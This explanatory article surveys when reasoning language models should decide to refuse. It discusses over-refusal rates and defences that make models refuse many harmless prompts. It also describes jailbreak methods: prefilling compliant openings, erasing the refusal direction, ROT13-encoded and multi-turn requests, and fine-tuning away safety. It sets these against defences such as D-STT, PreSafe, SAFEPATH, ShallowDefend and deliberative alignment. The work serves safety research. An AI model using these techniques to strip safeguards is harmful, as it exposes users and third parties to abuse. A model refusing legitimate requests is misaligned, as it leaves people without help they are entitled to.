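# Where in a long reasoning trace a language model should decide to refuse

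## How a reasoning model comes to refuse, and the points where it can

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A response that declines a request is a *refusal*, and its opposite is *compliance*. *Reasoning models*, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long *reasoning trace*, also called thinking or chain of thought, before the *final response* meant for the user. Such a model could start to refuse before the trace begins, during it, or after the final response has begun. Software around the model can also cut off the model's output. Researchers and developers disagree about which of these points is the right one.

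### From prompt to final response

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt, which consists of the user's message and a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode information about the text so far. The model uses the activations at the last position to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces all of its output this way, and each token stays in the text unless the software has a way to remove it.

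*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) points out that a chat model without a reasoning trace has to decide at the boundary between prompt and response whether to refuse, because the first words it generates already begin either an apology or an offer of help. The model can still start to help and break off two sentences later. But safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens (a weakness known as shallow safety alignment), so a response that starts by complying tends to continue complying.

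A reasoning model writes a trace between the prompt and the final response. A special marker opens the trace, the model writes it token by token, and a second marker closes it before the response begins. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the trace. Commercial products don't always follow this order. Some OpenAI models can show the user text before and between stretches of thinking, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, describes models that skip the trace on simple requests or think again between uses of a tool. Experiments on refusal mostly use the basic order of prompt, trace, marker and response.

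### One request at four points

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and why. Parents and cleaners have good reason to ask this, but someone who wants to hurt a flatmate could send the same words. A short warning like those printed on bottles would help the parent and give the person planning harm very little. A detailed account of amounts and conditions would be more useful to that person. Whether the exchange does harm therefore depends partly on the answer, which the model has not yet written when it reads the question.

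At the end of the prompt, the model has only the wording of the question, any earlier conversation, and any instructions from the company running the service. It has processed a few dozen tokens, and the user has seen no output. Refusing at this point takes the least compute, but it also rests on the least evidence, because the model must weigh the word "dangerous" against an everyday tone with nothing else to help it decide.

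During the trace, the model can write out who might ask such a question, recall the developer's policy, and sketch an answer. The sketch may say no more than a warning label would, or it may start to move towards quantities. Either way, it becomes input for every later token. Each sentence also adds to the customer's bill, because OpenAI and Anthropic charge for reasoning tokens as output whether or not the customer can read them. Both companies show users a summary or nothing, never the raw trace. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, offers the trace itself for models that support it, according to its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*. A user who can read the trace may see quantities in the sketch before the model refuses, and the refusal then comes too late to withhold them.

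The transition from trace to response is only a few tokens long, consisting of the closing marker and the first words of the answer. It resembles the point at which a chat model has to either answer or refuse, except that the context now includes the finished trace. By then the customer has paid for all the reasoning, and a refusal still withholds the entire answer.

Once the model is writing its response, it or an outside monitor can judge the actual text instead of predicting it, for example when the answer on cleaning products moves from a warning to a procedure. But most chat services stream their answers, showing each piece as the model generates it. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output when a refusal arrives mid-stream, though it still charges for the output already sent. (When its safety system refuses before any output, it charges only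 in certain categories, including biological harm.) The user may already have read the partial answer by the time the developer removes it. A service can avoid this by holding the answer back until a check is complete, but then the user has to wait.

### Two ways to be wrong

Refusing to warn the parent is one mistake, and giving the flatmate's enemy a usable method is the other. The standard measure of the first kind is the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The standard measure of the second is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that end in harmful compliance. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone.

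Refusing harmful requests can conflict with answering harmless ones because the two kinds of request can look alike. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 80,000 harmless prompts that models are apt to refuse, cites a shopkeeper who wants to know about common shoplifting methods. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. If a model rated how suspicious each request was and refused those above some threshold, lowering the threshold would make it refuse more attackers, but also the shopkeeper and the programmer.

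Safety retraining can make attacks on a model less successful while increasing over-refusal, or do the opposite. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested published safety methods on deliberately hard prompts. ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safety reasoning that the model itself produced, cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised the over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which trains a model on a thousand examples of reasoning about a safety policy, cut the over-refusal rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised the attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%.

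Comparisons between models are less tidy. Across 32 models of 2024 and earlier, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting harmful prompts and rejecting harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found practically no correlation between the two error rates, at −0.032. Some of their results on the *OR-Bench* prompts:

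| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Part of the disagreement is probably due to the studies counting different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model that gives a harmless reply to a hateful prompt does well on the second measure without refusing. (Al Hasan and Biswas's harmful-compliance figures also shifted a good deal with the choice of grading model, while their over-refusal figures hardly moved.) The rest is a difference in skill. Llama and DeepSeek sit at opposite ends of a trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal, but Qwen does well on both and Airavata badly on both, which a difference in refusal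 threshold alone cannot explain. Some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the trade-off holds only for a given level of that ability. A proposal to move the point of refusal is worthwhile if it improves that ability, because it is easy to lower attack success by refusing more people.

### Prefilling, probes and the refusal direction

*Prefilling* means fixing the first words of a model's trace or response so that it must continue from them. It works because the model processes inserted tokens the same way as tokens it generated. Yamaguchi and colleagues prefilled a model's trace with one opening sentence, let the model finish 15 times, and measured how often it complied. Attackers prefill the start of a compliant answer, and defenders prefill a safety reminder. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefilled responses, but anyone running an open-weight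 model on their own hardware can prefill any text.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. In Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, the property is whether the model will refuse, and the probe is a logistic regression:

P(refusal | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one position, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe gives a refusal signal after every token in a trace. With 256 training examples, it reached over 95% accuracy. However, Yin and colleagues took the refusals from a collection of harmful requests and the ordinary answers from everyday chat, so a high score may partly reflect a harmful topic rather than a coming refusal. Ri and colleagues reduced that risk by training on harmful and harmless requests together and labeling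 each by the model's eventual response. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Evidence that it does came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at the fixed tokens just after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

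r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed this difference at each layer and position and kept the one that controlled refusal best as the *refusal direction*, r. When they removed the component along r from all activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Both results held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

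*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, rather than a single one. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. In reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction raised harmful compliance less reliably than in chat models and typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%, so refusal seems harder to separate from the rest of what these models do.

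### What "decision" can mean

Suppose the cleaning-products question ends in a refusal, and someone asks when the model decided. There are at least three defensible answers.

A model's activations may predict refusal long before its words do. Ri and colleagues could tell eventual refusals from eventual compliance at the first token of the trace, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 depending on the model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But in several poorly aligned models, Yin and colleagues saw a refusal signal that stayed high through most of the trace and then dropped sharply just before the response, and the models complied.

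A reasoning trace is committed to refusal when nearly every continuation ends in refusal. To measure this, researchers cut the trace, generate many endings and count the refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated ten endings after each sentence. Ri and colleagues used 100 final responses per cut and called the outcome "locked" if at most 5% or at least 95% were refusals. A trace can contain a sentence in favour of refusing and still lead to compliance most of the time, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is committed.

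Enforcement happens outside the model's text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes, which arrive as ordinary text, from those imposed by a streaming classifier, a monitor that scores text during generation and can end the stream. The model and the classifier can disagree. For example, a classifier could halt a good warning about cleaning products, and Anthropic acknowledges that benign work sometimes triggers its classifiers. After a halt, developers can have the refused request passed to another Claude model.

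A refusal can be predictable at the first token of the trace, locked in by the text halfway through, and enforced only when the answer starts to appear. Much apparent disagreement about timing disappears once these stages are distinguished. The remaining dispute is over where developers should place the decision they rely on. Some would have the model decide before the trace begins, when refusing takes the least compute and no harmful reasoning exists. Others want the model to decide during the trace, by checking the request against a written policy before it answers. Supporters of backtracking would train the model to discard what it has already written, so that it never has to continue from a bad start. Still others would leave the final decision to a monitor that judges the output as it appears.

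## The case for deciding before the reasoning starts

Refusing at the end of the prompt saves the compute needed to generate a trace and leaves no harmful reasoning behind. Supporters of deciding this early also argue that the first tokens of an output largely determine the rest, so a little training at that point, or even a few fixed words, can change the whole response.

Another argument applies only to reasoning models. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters handled harmful requests far more safely with the reasoning trace switched off than with it on. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models could already recognise such requests and that writing the trace suppressed this ability.

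Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) saw the same effect in *SAFEPATH* when they left the trace empty by prefilling the marker that closes it. On 60 harmful requests from the StrongReject test set, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score fell from 49.2% to 0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 37.3% to 0.4%. An empty trace is a poor general remedy, though, because it also removes the benefit of reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 70% to 13.3%. The proposal is therefore to decide on each request first, refuse the harmful ones at once, and give the others a full trace.

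Both groups used small DeepSeek-R1 models with notably weak safety training. Their finding that a trace undoes refusal may not hold for a model whose developer trained the reasoning itself for safety.

### Shallow safety alignment

The claim about first tokens comes from research on chat models without a reasoning trace. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. GPT-4 judged the models' responses to 330 harmful instructions.

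The chat models' refusals were formulaic. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then prefilled openings like these into the base models' responses and let the models continue:

| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B, harmful responses | Gemma-7B, harmful responses |
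|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they just declined, and the base models had learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its responses begin.

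To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues needed to compare the models partway through a harmful answer. They generated one for each instruction with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then gave each chat model and its base model the instruction x and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution is from another:

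D(k) = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, y_<k is the answer so far, and the two π are the probabilities from the chat model and the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the base model gives "I" a 10% chance as the next token and safety training raises that to 99%, the divergence is about 2.2, assuming the other tokens keep their relative shares.

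In both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. At the start of the response, the chat model was likely to refuse and the base model wasn't. Several tokens into a harmful answer, their predictions were nearly the same.

An extreme case shows why this is a problem. The probability of a complete harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

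P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, the probability of the whole answer is also 0, even if the model would still complete the answer with probability 1 once given that token. Such a model would never give the harmful answer in ordinary testing, but anyone able to supply the first token would get the rest every time.

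Real models came close to this. With no prefilled tokens, the chat models almost never complied. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied 42.1% of the time, and with ten, 51.5%. The rate rose only from 56.1% at 20 tokens to 57.0% at 40, so most of the increase came from the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues give the same explanation for attacks that search for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening likely, and for attacks that sample repeatedly with unusual settings until one response happens not to start with a refusal.

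Further training also does the most damage at the opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is fewer than four passes through the data. The chat model gave the first tokens of the harmful answers very low probabilities, so the training error and the resulting changes to the model were greatest there.

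This suggested a defence, which is also the best evidence that the opening matters causally. During fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues multiplied each token's influence on the model by a weight:

w_t = 2σ( β_t · [log π_aligned(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t)] )

π_θ is the model during fine-tuning, and σ is the same function as in the linear probe. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was in the original chat model. The constant β_t controls how quickly. Once a token has become about seven times as likely, its weight is 0.04 if β_t is 2, but still 0.90 if β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all others, so fine-tuning could change almost anything except the opening.

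Fine-tuning on the harmful examples then left Llama's attack success rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. Fine-tuning the model to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate to 23.4% without the constraint, but only 3.2% with it, while the quality score for the summaries fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The constraint is useful mainly to companies that run fine-tuning for customers, since anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can leave it out. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the idea to particular words instead of positions. It constrains the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version on harmful questions.

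### Why safety training mostly changes the opening

The training examples partly explain this. Human writers produce many of the refusals that models learn to imitate, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises responses that the model itself generates. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so the training can rarely penalise what would follow one. Qi and colleagues point out that neither procedure rewards a model for learning to refuse after a harmful opening.

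Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that a full refusal teaches the model little after its first words, even though the training covers every token of it. They start from the tendency of a language model to continue in the way a text has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, there is a position t_c after which the base model is almost certain of every next token:

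P_base(y_{t+1} | x, y_1, …, y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

The worse a model predicts a token during training, the more it learns from that token. The usual training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, has size 1 − p. If the model gave "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal and gave each of the closing words 0.99, the gradient has size 0.95 at "I" and only 0.01 at each closing word.

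Lyu and colleagues use this to bound the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Beyond t_c, the gradient is smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the scores, so a training step changes the predictions at late positions very little. Because the tokens there stay predictable, the next step also changes little, and the argument extends to any fixed number of sufficiently small steps. It covers both imitation of refusals and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. For the same reason, the model can still continue a harmful answer after training on refusals.

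The measurements support the mechanism better than the bound. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that base Llama models gave to each successive token. For both kinds of response, it rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They reasonably argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where several wordings would do. But at that value ε is 0.5, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Predictability probably explains part of the concentration, but the proof doesn't establish how much.

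*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the pattern to token position, because early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive more of the training signal, while the signal for late tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training gradient concentrates on the positions where the harm of a response is still undecided and vanishes after them. On this account, once the opening has fixed whether a response will be harmful, training cannot reward or penalize anything later in it.

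These explanations differ on whether shallow alignment is avoidable. If position alone weakens the signal, deep alignment will always be difficult. Different training examples should help if the cause is instead that late refusal tokens are predictable, or that everything has already been decided by then.

Recent results favour the more hopeful reading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 with a staged programme. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to reason about safety. After this training, KL divergence from the original model stays high throughout the trace and answer on safety prompts, but low throughout on general ones. High divergence shows that training changed the model's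 behaviour at that point in the response, although it doesn't by itself show that the new behaviour is safe.

Shallow alignment, then, looks more like a result of how developers trained chat models up to 2024 than a permanent limit. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety alignment should extend further into the response, and trained a model to return to refusing after a harmful start. Supporters of an early decision would keep it at the opening, where the model's course is easiest to change, and make it harder to overturn.

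### Fixing a single token

In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce D-STT, a method that needs no training and sets only the first token of each response. They collect refusals from a chat model, count how often each token comes first, and draw the first token of every future response from that distribution. The model writes the rest as usual. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, that first token is always "I".

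Starting a response with "I" rules out openings such as "Sure", on which many attacks depend, but still allows helpful answers, which can start with "I'd suggest". On the chat model Vicuna-7B, D-STT cut the success rate of an attack that appends optimised text to the prompt from 98% to 0%. On Llama-2, it added 2% to the response time. It hurt performance more in programming, where an answer should begin with code. Even after Gu and colleagues removed the extra sentence that "I" introduced, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.4% of a set of coding problems, down from 72.0%.

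Gu and colleagues also found that every refusal they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I". They take this as a sign that advanced models still rely on the shortcut. This is weak evidence, because most polite refusals in English begin with "I" regardless of how the model arrived at them. To test for the shortcut, researchers would have to change the opening and check whether the model still refuses.

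### Training the decision into the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues train a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it writes anything. Their method, PreSafe, starts with a safer model, such as the same model with its reasoning trace turned off. They record which requests the safer model refuses and train BERT, a small language model suited to classification, to predict those decisions. BERT then assigns each training request a refusal probability p′.

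Next they average the reasoning model's last-layer activations over the prompt and add a temporary linear layer that turns the average into a refusal probability p. Training adjusts the whole model so that p approaches p′. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests without a trace and to reason through harmless ones:

L = L_task + λ · L_align

L_task is the error on the written responses, L_align is the mismatch between p and p′, and λ sets the balance between them. Afterwards Chen and colleagues discard the classifier and the linear layer, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run. They used about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, all generated with GPT-5.

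PreSafe reduced the attack success rate on StrongReject in six reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The rates ranged from 26.0% to 67.0% before PreSafe and from 2.9% to 7.1% after. In the two models that Chen and colleagues checked on mathematics and science tests, scores stayed close to the original.

PreSafe's most informative experiment sets λ to 0, which leaves only the fine-tuning on written responses. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model complied with 64.4% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. Fine-tuning alone lowered that to 53.6%, and the full method lowered it to 18.8%. Both versions learned to refuse before the trace, so timing can't explain the difference between them. Much of PreSafe's success comes from better recognition of harmful requests, and a method that acts later might benefit from the same kind of training.

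### Opening the trace with a reminder

SAFEPATH, by Jeung and colleagues, leaves more of the decision to the reasoning. It trains a model to begin its trace with a fixed eight-token phrase, "Let's think about safety first", whenever a request is harmful. The training loss covers only those eight tokens and doesn't specify how the trace should continue.

Jeung and colleagues trained SAFEPATH on 400 harmful prompts for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems for the 8-billion-parameter model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took a minute and a half, compared with more than seven hours for a method that trains the model to open its trace by refusing outright. Much of that gap exists because they ran the comparison method for 10,000 steps and SAFEPATH for 20.

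| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (StrongReject) | 49.2% | 10.4% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompts that an attacking model rewrites repeatedly | 66.3% | 27.5% | 95.0% | 26.3% |
| Trace prefilled with a compliant opening | 26.2% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 8.6% |
| Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 90.4% | 84.0% |

The wording of the opening matters a good deal. Jeung and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with two blunter phrases, one calling the request harmful and the other declining to answer. Both reduced harmful responses more than the reminder did. But the model also began using them on mathematics problems and then stopped working on those problems, so its MATH500 score dropped to 47.6% with the warning and 75.8% with the refusal. A mistaken reminder does much less damage, because the model can think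 about safety, find nothing wrong and solve the problem.

Jeung and colleagues also inserted safety phrases into the reasoning trace without training the models. A phrase at the start of the trace led to lower harmfulness scores than a different phrase at the end, by 30.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 18.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. This supports early intervention, but because the wording also differed, position may not explain the whole gap.

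SAFEPATH is only partly an example of deciding early. The phrase brings up safety at the first token, but the model decides whether to refuse during the trace. The trained model also repeats the phrase as it reasons, 1.7 times per response on StrongReject and more than eight times on the rewritten prompts, though Jeung and colleagues hadn't trained it to do that. The repetitions suggest that on difficult prompts much of the protection comes from checks made during the trace.

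### Writing the decision down

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short opening controls the rest of a response and conclude that the defender should write that opening. They address conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Before every reply, their model writes a line assessing what the user really wants and whether helping could do harm, and then writes its decision, "comply" or "refuse".

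Ma and colleagues train this behavior using reinforcement learning with a simple rule as the reward. They built each training conversation from a request already labeled harmful or harmless. The model earns 1 if its decision in the final turn matches the label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. If no reply were required, the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else. The rule doesn't need a second model to judge the replies. A variant uses a judge and adds a third decision, which is to redirect the user to something safe.

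The harmful conversations came from five kinds of multi-turn attack, and an equal number of harmless ones matched them in length and form. With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Instructing the models to use the format, without training them, raised the share only to 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively.

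Ma and colleagues also tested whether the written decision controls the reply. When they overwrote it with "refuse", even untrained models replied safely in all 104 test conversations. When they overwrote it with "comply", the untrained models mostly complied, but the trained ones stayed much safer, so training had affected more than the written decision. Removing the written decision before training did more damage than any other change they tried.

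The protection still weakens further into the reply. Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then prefilled the start of a harmful answer after it. The trained Llama model resisted the attack for a while, but the trained Qwen3 model did little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues consider this outside the method's purpose because they assume an attacker controls only the user's messages.

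These results show that an explicit commitment helps at the start of a response, but not that it should come before the reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B has no reasoning trace, and in training Qwen3-8B wrote its trace before the assessment and the decision. The method therefore has the model decide before it answers, but not before it reasons.

### What early refusal costs harmless users

The reported over-refusal rates vary widely. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, while the PreSafe figures come from 500 everyday requests.

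| Method | Model | Harmless prompts | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-STT | Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| D-STT | Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| PreSafe | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Everyday | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| PreSafe | Qwen3-8B | Everyday | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| ShallowDefend | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend | Qwen3-8B | XSTest | 7.2% | 26.4% |

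The ShallowDefend rows are for the rule-based reward. On XSB, another over-refusal test, that version raised the refusal rate from 30.0% to 54.4% with Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% with Qwen3. Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, which is hard to reconcile with refusing more than half of the harmless prompts. Some of the gain in safety must come from refusing more prompts of every kind, harmless ones included.

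PreSafe's figures look better, but they come from everyday requests, which are an easy test. The figures are also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues report that an unmodified Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of everyday requests, while Ma and colleagues found that it refused only 7.2% of prompts chosen to look dangerous. The grading in the PreSafe test may have counted other unhelpful answers as refusals.

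SAFEPATH reports no result on a standard over-refusal test. The nearest evidence is that the trained model wrote its safety phrase on about one in five mathematics problems, even though they were harmless.

### The harm has to be visible in the request

Because an early decision rests on the prompt alone, these methods do worst when an attacker hides the purpose of a request. With PreSafe, between 14.0% and 24.8% of attacks using the disguised requests in WildJailbreak still succeeded, several times the rate for the plainer ones in StrongReject. SAFEPATH failed on more than a quarter of the prompts that an attacking model had rewritten. D-STT stopped most attacks that relied on an agreeable opening, but on three of its four models, between 38% and 46% of attacks that presented the request as a different task still succeeded.

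Deciding before the reasoning starts is harder in a conversation, because the final message may look innocent without the earlier ones. ShallowDefend's model reads the whole conversation before it decides, but 41.5% of Llama's responses to attacks written by people were unsafe after training with the rule-based reward, as were 24.8% of Qwen3's.

The training data also obscure a more basic problem: some requests can't be judged before the model answers them. PreSafe assigns each request a single refusal probability, and ShallowDefend's rule works only if it is known in advance whether a conversation is harmful. Ma and colleagues had to drop safe redirection from the rule-based version, because it would have given harmful conversations two acceptable decisions and the rule could recognise only one. The question about mixing cleaning products fits neither scheme, because the harm depends on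 an answer that the model hasn't written yet.

A developer could respond by using the early decision only for clear cases and letting the model reason about doubtful requests. That would keep most of the savings, since plainly harmful requests would never get a trace. But the model would have to identify doubtful requests, and a well-disguised harmful request looks clearly harmless.

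## The case for deciding during the reasoning

A well-disguised request looks harmless until the model works out what the user is asking for. Supporters of deciding during the reasoning want the model to work this out in its trace before choosing whether to refuse. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which announced the best-known version of this approach, OpenAI blamed both harmful compliance and over-refusal on two features of earlier models. Those models had to respond at once, however complicated the request, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples because their developers never showed them the rules.

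OpenAI illustrated this with a request written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user told the model to answer the hidden question without printing it, so at the start of its trace o1 had only scrambled letters and an odd instruction. It then decoded the letters and found a question about how to take payments for an adult website without the police tracing them. It noted that running such a site might be legal, but concluded that avoiding the police made this a request for help with wrongdoing, and refused.

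The trace adds computation but no new facts about the user, since those are all in the prompt. Supporters therefore compare refusal to mathematics. The wording of a problem fixes its answer, but a model that has to answer immediately often gets it wrong, as Jeung and colleagues saw when they emptied the trace. An ambiguous request may need similar work, because the model has to consider who might be asking, recall the relevant policy and apply it to the case. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* adds that a model that can excel at college-level mathematics can certainly understand a list of rules, so the hard part is getting it to act on them.

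Reasoning also gives the model options between refusing and fully complying. For the question about cleaning products, the model could use its trace to plan a warning that leaves out amounts and conditions. OpenAI calls this kind of answer, which helps within safe limits, a safe completion. A model that must choose whether to refuse or comply before it plans an answer can't easily produce one.

### How deliberative alignment works

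OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful without any safety data. It collects prompts and labels each with a safety category. For each prompt, it puts the policy for that category into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The model then writes a trace that discusses the policy and a response that complies with it. A judge model that also has the policy scores these examples, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

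OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. If x is the user's prompt, s the policy, z the trace and y the response, the model first generates

(z, y) ~ π(· | x, s)

and then learns to produce the same text without s, by minimising

L = −log π(z, y | x)

The traces refer to a policy that the model can no longer see. To predict them well, it has to memorise the policy and learn when each part applies. Researchers call this context distillation. A developer could instead leave the policy in every prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that a full policy slows responses and that the model may miss the relevant passage.

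In the last stage, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make the reasoning more effective. The judge again has the policy and supplies the reward. According to an explainer by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the judge scores only the responses at this stage, not the traces.

Earlier methods also used written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model applies written principles to label training data, but the model being trained learns only from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and how to apply them. It also does not need people to write traces or responses. In the paper behind the announcement, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argue that this will matter more over time, because fewer people are qualified to label the output of more capable models. Testing the stages separately, they found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong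 tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refined the reasoning.

### Results, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

In the o1 system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, a chat model without a reasoning trace. The error rates below are calculated from the card's scores.

| Error | Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | Standard harmful requests | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
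| Unsafe output | Harder harmful requests | 28.7% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe output | Toxic conversations (WildChat) | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Over-refusal | Standard harmless requests | 9.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that look unsafe (XSTest) | 7.6% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

Both kinds of error fell, so o1 had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just stricter. Safety improved much more than over-refusal did, and on XSTest the finished o1 kept little of o1-preview's gain. Results were more mixed for requests that combined text and images, where over-refusal dropped from 52% to 4% but unsafe output rose from 1% to 4%.

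These figures are two years old, and they don't isolate the effect of deliberation because the two models differ in much besides the trace, including general ability. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same policy with and without a trace.

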